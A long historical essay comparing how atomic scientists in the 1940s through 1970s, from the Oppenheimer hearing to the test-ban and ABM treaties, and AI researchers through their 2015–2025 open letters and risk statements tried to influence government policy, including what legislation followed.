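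The government had long known about Oppenheimer's support for left-wing causes and his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and early 1940s. He also admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviet Union. Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer, questioned him at length about the hydrogen bomb too, using advice he had given the commission in confidence as evidence against him. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said that his committee's opposition was not unqualified and permanent. Robb asked whether the annex had said that a super bomb should never be produced. Oppenheimer agreed that it had, and that it opposed the whole program, not only a crash effort.

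*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) includes testimony in Oppenheimer's defense from Fermi, Conant, Lilienthal and others. Rabi thought the proceeding was unnecessary because Oppenheimer was only a consultant: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him." Teller testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands.

The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer. The majority found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but also found that he had seriously disregarded the security system, was open to influence, had been less than candid in his testimony, and had behaved disturbingly over the hydrogen bomb. The dissenter, Ward Evans, pointed out that the commission had cleared him in 1947, when it already had most of the same information.

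On June 29, a day before Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire, the commissioners upheld the result by four to one. The majority relied on what it called defects of character, chiefly his untruthfulness, and on his associations with Communists. It said it was not judging his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. Henry Smyth, who had written the official account of the bomb project, cast the only vote in Oppenheimer's favor. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

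### How the scientists lost influence

Oppenheimer's case is the best-known example of marginalization, in which experts lose access to decisions or influence over them. But the atomic scientists' movement had been losing influence for years before 1954, for several reasons.

Classification helped officials win arguments without answering their critics. Groves predicted that the American monopoly would last twenty years, relying partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviets would find enough ore, but wartime secrecy rules had kept them from making their case properly, and Truman believed Groves. Secrecy also harmed the government. In January 1946 military planners assumed they could use 196 atomic bombs, although the country had only about seven at the end of that year. These cases are strong evidence that classification distorted decisions,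 though they do not prove that open debate would have favored the scientists.

Security clearances gave officials power over individual scientists. An adviser on nuclear weapons needed secret information to be useful, and the government he advised could withdraw his access to it. Oppenheimer's hearing is the clearest example, because the board counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him. But disagreement alone did not end a career. Rabi had signed the harsher of the two annexes, and he still succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee in 1952. Oppenheimer also had a past that his opponents could use and a personal enemy in Strauss. It is harder to tell how many lesser-known scientists kept quiet for fear of a hearing like Vought's, since people who stay silent leave few records. One sign of such fear is that Oak Ridge scientists became less willing to support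 international control in 1946, when they heard rumors that Congress would investigate them.

Officials could also look for experts who agreed with them, since the government needed to persuade only enough physicists to do the work. Groves failed to replace Acheson's consultants, but Baruch chose his own advisers, and supporters of the hydrogen bomb had the backing of Teller and Lawrence, who were as eminent as the scientists opposing it. In 1952 the commission opened a second weapons laboratory, which Teller had campaigned for, at Livermore, California.

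The scientists' manner may have made it easier to ignore them. After a meeting in October 1945, Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy, although Oppenheimer still helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The diplomat George Kennan found members of the movement politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens." These remarks show that some officials looked down on scientists, but they are poor evidence that the scientists' advice was naive. The scientists predicted when the Soviets would have a bomb much more accurately than Groves did.

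Von Hippel gives a simpler explanation for the movement's early decline. Once Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act, the public lost interest and the scientists went back to research and teaching. He dates their loss of influence to the period just after the Act, well before Fuchs confessed or Oppenheimer lost his clearance, and this timing supports his explanation. However, the evidence on public interest is thin, and the Federation of American Scientists still had nearly 2,500 members in 1948, according to its *Our History*. But most members had other jobs, and their 1945 campaign had depended on volunteers who could leave their laboratories for weeks at a time. Groves, Strauss and the staff of the congressional committee, by contrast, worked on atomic policy for a living.

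## Scientists regain influence over test bans and missile defence, 1954 to 1972

Atomic scientists regained some influence after Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, and scientists had a part in two later agreements with the Soviet Union. A treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests above ground, and a treaty of 1972 limited defenses against missiles. The scientists involved included some who had built nuclear weapons and some who had never worked on them.

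### Fallout becomes measurable

In March 1954, a month before Oppenheimer's hearing began, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The test, code-named Bravo, released 15 megatons of energy, equal to 15 million tons of TNT. The wind carried the radioactive debris, or fallout, in a direction nobody had predicted, onto the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. Von Hippel writes that the US government hushed up what happened on Rongelap, where many children later developed thyroid tumors. But the boat returned to Japan with a severely ill crew, which the government could not hide. One man died, and there was a worldwide outcry.

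About half the radioactivity from such large tests rose into the stratosphere and came down slowly over the whole planet, in doses too small for anyone to feel. Scientists used two substances in the fallout to estimate the harm.

Strontium-90 loses half its radioactivity in about 30 years. The body treats it much like calcium, so it collects in bones and teeth. In December 1958 a citizens' group in St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, began collecting baby teeth, which preserve a record of what a child absorbed while the teeth were forming. With help from churches and scout troops, it gathered almost 15,000 in the first year, according to Washington University's Becker Medical Library. The laboratory that measured the teeth did not begin work until 1961.

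The survey's best-known finding is that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. This finding came too late to influence the 1963 treaty, because those children kept their baby teeth for years afterwards. But the researchers had published their first results in November 1961, according to WordDisk's *Baby Tooth Survey*, and these showed levels rising steadily through the 1950s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that Eric Reiss, a St. Louis physician, presented results to the Senate in support of the treaty. President John F. Kennedy was already seeking a test ban when the tooth data reached his science adviser, so the data probably did more to help get the treaty ratified than to start the negotiations.

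The other substance was carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon produced when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike nitrogen in the air. It enters all living things and takes about 5,700 years to lose half its radioactivity. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, began calculating the effects of carbon-14 in 1957. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet program, had asked him for an article attacking American plans for a "clean" bomb, which would get nearly all its energy from fusion and leave little fallout. Teller had turned Eisenhower against a test ban by promising such weapons.

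Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, argued that even a clean bomb would do harm, because fusion releases neutrons too. For each megaton, he in effect multiplied three estimates, with the dose in roentgens, a unit of radiation:

30 billion people × 0.00075 roentgens each × 0.0003 victims per roentgen = about 6,700 victims

With his own rounding, he got 6,600, spread over about 8,000 years. Adding the effects of strontium and cesium brought the total to about 10,000 per megaton. The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small, and therefore that a tiny dose to each of billions of people causes many illnesses. Nobody could confirm this by counting cases, because the extra cancers could not be picked out from the ordinary ones.

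Willard Libby, a chemist who supported testing, dismissed the added carbon-14 as insignificant beside the natural amount. Sakharov replied to this kind of argument that two world wars had added less than 10 percent to the century's death rate, and that this did not make war normal. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, von Hippel (2022) used later dose and risk estimates to calculate that carbon-14 from all atmospheric tests would cause between 1.3 and 5.2 million serious illnesses. Sakharov's method gives about 3 million, which is within that range. The agreement is partly luck, because Sakharov assumed a future population three times as large as the United Nations did, but a lower risk of cancer.

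### Pauling's petition

In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling wrote to thousands of American scientists asking them to support an end to nuclear tests, and more than 2,000 agreed within ten days, according to the National Library of Medicine. Pauling had never worked on the bomb, so his campaign was not strictly an insider warning. Eisenhower complained about scientists who seemed to be "out of their own field of competence." In January 1958 Pauling presented an international version of the appeal to the United Nations with 9,235 signatures. It eventually gathered 11,021 signatures from 49 countries, including more than 200 from signers in the Soviet Union.

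The petition asked for an international agreement to stop testing, but *Time* objected that it did not mention inspection. One signer, the Harvard biologist Kenneth Thimann, called testing a good place to begin because others could easily observe a violation, according to the student newspaper report *University professors sign petition seeking end*. This was true of explosions in the air, but much less so of explosions underground.

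In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee summoned Pauling and asked whether Communists had helped his campaign. He explained his own views at length but would not name the people who had gathered signatures, because he expected the senators to use the names for reprisals (*Anti-Test Campaign*, a news report on Papers Past). By refusing, he risked jail for contempt of Congress. Thomas Dodd, the acting chairman, replied in *The Case of Dr. Pauling* that reprisals were out of the question, since many of the helpers were foreigners, and that a petition is by nature a public act. The Academy of Achievement writes that Pauling also lost research funding and his post of 33 years at the California Institute of Technology because of his activism.

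Like Oppenheimer's hearing, the inquiry involved suspected Communist ties, but it could not silence Pauling in the same way. He had no security clearance to lose and did not need one, because he could make his case from published science.

### Sakharov's appeals and the 1963 treaty

Sakharov could not campaign in public, so he tried to persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In September 1958, during a Soviet pause in testing, he took his proposals to Kurchatov. According to the memoirs excerpted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), he proposed that the Soviet Union not resume testing within a year, redesign its new bombs so that it could deploy them untested, and replace explosions with computer calculations and partial experiments. Kurchatov agreed and flew to see Khrushchev in the Crimea. Khrushchev rejected the plan and, Sakharov heard, never trusted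 Kurchatov again.

In July 1961 Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting of weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume. Sakharov was the only one to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Khrushchev replied that he would be a "jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov then helped prepare the tests, including a 50-megaton explosion that October, the largest in history. In 1962 he tried desperately to prevent a test that he considered technically pointless, and he wept when he failed. The two superpowers set off 176 explosions in 1961 and 1962, with a combined yield of 264 megatons.

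By 1963 negotiations for a complete ban had stalled because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites because an underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Sakharov urged his government to accept an American proposal to ban tests everywhere except underground. This time the leadership agreed, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty in Moscow that summer.

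The American Institute of Physics credits Sakharov with convincing the Soviet leaders to accept the 1963 test ban, but the main evidence for his role is his own memoirs. The Cuban missile crisis, which brought the superpowers close to war in October 1962, explains why the leaders signed better than scientific argument does, since Pauling and Sakharov had been making much the same case for five years.

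But the crisis does not explain why the governments agreed about fallout in particular. The treaty did not cover the missiles that had caused the crisis. Years of protest over fallout had made a test ban an obvious thing to offer the public, and atmospheric tests were easy to detect without inspectors, as Fermi and Rabi had pointed out in 1949. The scientists therefore probably influenced what the governments agreed to more than when they agreed.

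They did not get an end to testing. Designers on both sides continued to develop weapons through underground tests, and Alvarez and Mangano (2022) acknowledge that the treaty did not slow the nuclear buildup. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but their later explosions added only 31 megatons to the 409 that the three signatories had already released. A treaty banning underground tests opened for signature only in 1996 and has still not come into force.

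### Why decoys defeat interceptors

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson decided to build Sentinel, a system of antiballistic missiles (ABMs) to destroy incoming warheads. His science advisers had argued that an enemy could easily defeat it and would respond by building more missiles. Rathjens and Kaysen write that Johnson had reason to fear Republican attacks in the 1968 election if he did nothing. Officially, the system was a thin shield against China, which did not yet have missiles that could reach the United States.

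Sentinel relied mainly on the Spartan, an interceptor with a range of about 400 miles that would explode a nuclear warhead in space. Because space has no air to slow light objects, a metallic balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and radar cannot readily tell them apart until they reenter the atmosphere. An attacker can also release chaff, masses of tiny metal strips that confuse the radar. If each enemy missile carries one warhead and nine convincing balloons, the defender has to fire at least ten interceptors per missile to be sure of aiming at the warhead, and a balloon is much cheaper than an interceptor.

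Some critics added that even a weak defense would provoke an arms buildup. The Soviet Union had put fewer than 100 interceptors around Moscow, and the Pentagon had used them to justify missiles that each carried several warheads.

The physicist Hans Bethe, a leading figure at wartime Los Alamos, had opposed missile defense for years as a government adviser. When he saw that he was losing the argument within the government, he prepared to make it publicly. He got the Defense Department's permission to use previously classified material, and in March 1968 he and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who also advised the government, published their case in *Scientific American*. Unlike the scientists who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in secret, Bethe and Garwin gave people without security clearances enough detail to question officials.

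### Bombs in the suburbs

Most people might still have ignored the issue if the Army had not chosen sites near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other large cities. The Spartan missile had a long range, so it did not need to be so close to them. The only reason to put it there was to allow for a much larger defense against the Soviet Union, which the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had said would not work at any price. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter from a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes what followed the Army's choice of sites.

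In October 1968 John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, read in a local newspaper that the Army was considering missile sites in his area. He and a few colleagues studied the subject for two weeks and then contacted reporters. Within days, residents were calling to ask how they could help. At one briefing, an Army colonel refused "for security reasons" to say how far from Chicago the missiles could be. The physicists pointed out to journalists that anyone could work this out from the Spartan missile's published range. At a meeting in the suburb of Westchester, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people voted against the site.

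The Argonne group emphasized that a warhead might explode by accident, though they thought this very unlikely and most of them worried much more about the arms race. One member, David Inglis, admitted that they used the danger to "wake people up." They defended the tactic by saying that an accident might be as likely as a missile attack on Chicago. The argument was fair, but moving the missiles would be enough to answer it.

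In March 1969, President Richard Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities, gave them the new task of protecting American missiles, and renamed the system Safeguard. By then, however, members of Congress were asking whether it would work. Senate committees questioned critics as well as officials. Bethe told one committee that the components were "well designed" and accepted a short-range interceptor for defending missile bases, but he doubted that the Spartan could deal with decoys (Time's *The ABM*). That summer, Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break a tie in the Senate before construction could begin at the first two sites.

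The critics had lost the vote, but the administration could not build much more. In 1970 the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected four proposed sites for defence against China, and the Senate barely approved two others. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each country to two sites and a total of 200 interceptors. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site and 100 interceptors.

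Primack and von Hippel sympathize with the scientists, but their best evidence comes from officials on the other side. A Defense Department study found that newspapers had begun to turn against Sentinel when nuclear physicists started the Chicago protests. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, told Congress he had accepted the 1972 limits because he no longer expected legislators to pay for the full system. The suburban protests gave the experts an audience, but they alone cannot explain why senators kept refusing the money after the missiles were moved away from the suburbs.

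### Pugwash and the Soviet side

The ABM treaty also needed Soviet agreement. American campaigners had no way to lobby in Moscow, but scientists had a channel through the Pugwash conferences. In July 1955 eleven scientists and thinkers, led by the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, issued the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which called on scientists of all countries to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. The first meeting took place in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and Rotblat later led the conferences.

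Soviet officials at first saw missile defense as harmless, since it killed no one. At Pugwash meetings in the mid-1960s, American scientists explained why the interceptors around Moscow looked threatening to Washington. A country that could stop missiles might feel safe enough to attack, so its rival would build more missiles. The Harvard chemist Paul Doty and Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, ran a smaller series of talks on the same subject. A draft report that Millionshchikov wrote for the academy in 1972 credits these informal discussions with the ABM treaty and other agreements. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied such networks in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gave von Hippel the draft.

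That is unusually direct evidence, but Millionshchikov was describing the value of his own work, and the report does not show what the Soviet leaders were thinking when they signed. They had a more ordinary motive too, because Nixon was offering to trade away Safeguard. They could also have heard the argument from a Soviet scientist. In 1967 Sakharov wrote to his government in favor of an American proposal to halt missile defenses, and officials refused to let him publish an article on the subject.

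The Soviet government also controlled who could attend. It barred Sakharov from Pugwash because of his secret work, according to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*. This control made the meetings a poor outlet for dissent, but it also meant the government was willing to listen to the Soviet participants. Pugwash probably helped Soviet officials understand the case for a treaty earlier, but it is much harder to show that they would have refused one without it.

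The manifesto may have had some of its influence later. Eduard Shevardnadze, Soviet foreign minister under Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s, traced their "new thinking" on security to its line, "We have to learn to think in a new way." Any such influence came 30 years after the manifesto and depended on a leader who wanted such ideas.

### Conditions for success

The American campaigns can be compared with two from the 1940s.

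| Campaign | Harm people could picture | Organized public | Open hearings | Specific request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Hiroshima | Yes | Yes | Reject the May-Johnson bill | Mostly won |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Little public information | No | No | Do not start the program | Lost |
| Test ban, 1957–63 | A sick crew and children's teeth | Yes | Yes | Stop nuclear tests | Partly won |
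| Missile defense, 1967–72 | Warheads near homes | Yes | Yes | Do not deploy the system | Mostly won |

A specific request was not enough, since Oppenheimer's committee had made one. Organized citizens and open hearings mattered because they gave scientists a way to be heard after a president had rejected their advice. But these are only four cases, and the conditions reinforced one another. Fallout and warheads in the suburbs helped get the public involved, and public pressure helped bring about the hearings. The pattern fits only the American side. Sakharov had no public or legislature to turn to, and his government accepted his advice once that advice suited its leaders.

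The armed forces also gave up fairly little under the limits that scientists won. Weapons designers could keep testing underground, and many experts thought that the interceptors would not have worked anyway. When the superpowers signed the ABM treaty, each was on its way to 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles.

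## AI researchers' risk statements and pause letters, 2015 to 2025

Physicists who fought missile defense could ask Congress to stop funding one system, but AI researchers worried about their field's direction had no single system to oppose and disagreed about what to do. Between 2015 and 2025 they signed five main texts. Some only stated a concern, while others asked fellow developers to change course, demanded a law, or called for protection for employees who speak out. A statement of concern doesn't commit its signers to a remedy, so almost anybody can sign one, but it gives a government little to act on.

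### The 2015 letter on research priorities

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, organized the first letter. CSER, a research center in Cambridge, England, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by January 11, 2015. The count later passed 11,000.

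The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for research on how to make AI systems do what people want and listed topics to study. It described the dangers only as "potential pitfalls" and suggested that AI might help end disease and poverty. The signers included the three founders of the London laboratory DeepMind, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed.

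The letter didn't require its signers to give anything up. Within days, it brought the institute a $10 million donation from Musk for safety research. But that December, he and another signer, Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI, one of the companies that later letters asked to slow down.

### The call for a six-month pause

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to voluntarily stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. If the developers could not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

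"Pause Giant AI Experiments," an open letter published in March 2023, quoted OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used in training. The letter responded, "That point is now."

Kahn (2023) listed Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, among the more than 1,100 early signers. Bengio and Stuart Russell, coauthor of a standard AI textbook, also signed. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* reported that some DeepMind engineers had signed too. But few people at the leading laboratories did, so most of the signatures came from outside the companies that would have had to pause.

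The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4." The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run but gave no number. OpenAI had not disclosed that amount for GPT-4, so a rival that wanted to comply could not have known where the limit was. The letter also did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. It called for a pause of "at least" six months, so people who wanted a short break could sign alongside people who wanted an indefinite halt.

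For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signers of the pause letter, received 37 replies, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Almost none of the respondents had much hope that laboratories would stop for six months, and a large majority did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line." Several signed to get the attention of regulators and the public. Others, such as the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, hoped the letter would give companies cover for being cautious. The study was a student paper without peer review and covered only the minority who replied, so its proportions may not hold for the other signers. It is still good evidence that signing did not mean agreeing with the text. Szilard had rewritten his 1945 petition to win more support, whereas the institute's staff wrote their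 letter with a few advisers and showed most signers a finished version.

No pause followed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not commit it to a pause. In May Google announced that it was training its next model, Gemini. The institute had argued that laboratories might welcome a pause if a public commitment by all of them removed the pressure to compete. Unlike Szilard's 1939 agreement, which one refusal was enough to end, the proposed pause did not win the agreement of any leading laboratory.

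### Hinton leaves Google, and 22 words on extinction

On May 1, 2023, Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He added that Google had "acted very responsibly," according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He also worried about convincing fake images and text, and about AI's effect on jobs. Newspapers around the world reported what he said, whereas wartime secrecy had kept Joseph Rotblat from explaining publicly why he left Los Alamos.

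The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by its release, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

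The statement gives no probability or date and does not say who should do what. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, chose this form because, as he told Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, a menu of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message. He also said that many people in the field had voiced such fears only in private. A public list showed each of them how many others agreed, which a detailed proposal might not have done. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, after pranksters had added false names to the March letter.

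The sentence was short enough that people with incompatible plans could sign it. Altman wanted government licenses for the most powerful models and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Others wanted a pause. An official who accepted the sentence would still not have known which policy to pursue, and a company could endorse it without changing its plans.

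In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. Unlike those scientists, the statement's signers could speak in public, but they had no equivalent of the May-Johnson bill to campaign against. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) doubt that nuclear controls would work for AI, because private companies lead its development. By their count, firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

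### Protection for employees who speak

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), the letter of June 4, 2024, made a much narrower request. It said that AI companies knew things about their systems' dangers that they had little obligation to share. Employees could have told the public, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. The letter added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they mainly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks came from legal conduct.

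The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by taking away money that employees had already earned.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- They would allow employees to raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
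- They would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Only 13 people signed the letter, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter from outside the companies.

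The low number reflects the financial risk of signing. Engadget, citing a Vox investigation, reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between promising not to criticize the company and possibly losing their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign that promise, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. OpenAI withdrew the threat in May, before the letter appeared, so the credit for that belongs to Kokotajlo's refusal and Vox's reporting.

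In 2018 Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to apply AI to drone surveillance and targeting, and the company dropped it, as Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* recounts. The workers were opposing a specific contract, and their employer could cancel it.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence," meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement said governments should not lift the ban until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Hinton,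 Bengio and Russell alongside the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, some from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The statement called for a law, but its signers did not agree on how strict that law should be. Fortune (2025) described the statement as a call for a ban, while Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or the public approved. It also gives no way to tell before training whether a model would be superintelligent, so it is harder to enforce than a limit on computation.

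The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, claimed that 95 percent did not want a race to superintelligence, apparently because only 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. The 64 percent figure is better evidence, since the other 95 percent could have included people who wanted modest rules or had no opinion.

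The table compares what each text asked with the support it got from the heads of the leading laboratories.

| Text | Kind of request | Leading laboratory heads who signed | What it left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Ask peers to do more safety research | Hassabis | Which dangers mattered most |
| March 2023 | Ask peers to pause, with law as the fallback | None | The limit and how to check it |
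| May 2023 | State a concern | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Who should act, and how |
| June 2024 | Claim protection for speakers | None | Which concerns count as "risk-related" |
| October 2025 | Demand a prohibition in law | None | Who decides when to lift it |

The laboratory heads signed only texts that required nothing specific of their companies. The employees who organized a letter in July 2026 sought a middle course. They asked for the means to slow AI without asking anyone to use them yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi thought this distinction had widened the letter's support.

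### What governments did

Six months after the pause letter, its organizer, the Future of Life Institute, published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). It pointed to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House since the letter. The letter may not have caused these developments. The European Commission had proposed its law in 2021, and OpenAI's ChatGPT had made AI a political subject before the letter.

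On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to share information about risks. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best existing ones, as the legal publisher JD Supra noted. The pause letter had set roughly the same limit, but the commitments let companies train models above it as long as they tested them. The privacy group EPIC pointed out that the White House had not announced any way to enforce the commitments.

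The scientists and executives had access to government. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Joe Biden that May, and executives at five of the seven companies signed the extinction statement. But Meta made the same commitments although its leaders had not signed, so the statement was probably not why the companies agreed.

In a speech on October 26, 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement to help justify holding an AI summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center. At the summit on November 1, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, and Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in AI.

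On October 30, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 computing operations and to share safety test results with the government. The order partly met the pause letter's call for tracking powerful AI systems and large pools of computing power. That resemblance alone does not prove the letter influenced the order, since officials had many other advisers. A president can revoke an executive order without a vote in Congress, and President Donald Trump revoked this one on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

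Meanwhile, campaigners had turned to California, where SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The bill had direct links to the earlier warnings, since the political arm of the Center for AI Safety cosponsored it and Hinton and Bengio publicly supported it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

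Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects safety employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Hilton and colleagues had asked for this kind of channel. They had also asked for protection for employees who go public, which the law does not provide. Their letter helped put the issue on the agenda, though SB 1047 already contained whistleblower protections and the governor's experts also recommended them.

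### Suspicion that the warnings were marketing

On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. A company that calls its product dangerous implies that the product is powerful, which may impress investors. Licensing might also burden a small rival more than it would OpenAI. Critics of the pause letter suspected Musk of trying to slow his competitors. In the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark called the suspicion "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. But Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, and he launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

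The charge is most plausible for company heads. It does not fit Kokotajlo, who risked most of his wealth, or professors with no product to sell. How the companies and their heads responded to legislation is a better test of their motives than their general warnings, which required nothing of them. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he wanted government intervention, yet OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year, arguing that such rules should be federal. After SB 1047 was amended, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and it later endorsed SB 53. Musk supported SB 1047 although it would have covered xAI.

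In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that people who now feared advanced AI had earlier promoted it as humanity's savior, and that this had encouraged billionaires and companies to build it. The history of OpenAI gives the argument some support. Szilard's warning to Roosevelt and the 2015 letter both told powerful people that a technology was worth having, although the first was meant to start a weapons program and the second to make AI safer.

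### Present harms and the cost of attention

The pause letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Three of its authors, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, criticized the letter. Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher the letter cited, argued that AI did not need human-level intelligence to increase the danger of nuclear war or climate change, because existing systems could already influence people's decisions about both.

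Tegmark replied that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. The letter did mention propaganda and job losses, and the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried about misinformation, concentrated power and the environment as well as extinction. So the two camps shared more concerns than their argument suggested. But politicians have limited time, and the critics could reasonably fear that a dramatic future danger would take up all of it.

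Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this fear in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about catastrophic AI risks did not reduce concern about present ones. The experiments measured public attitudes just after reading a short text, so they do not show how legislators spent their time.

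### Signers who kept building, and researchers who disagreed

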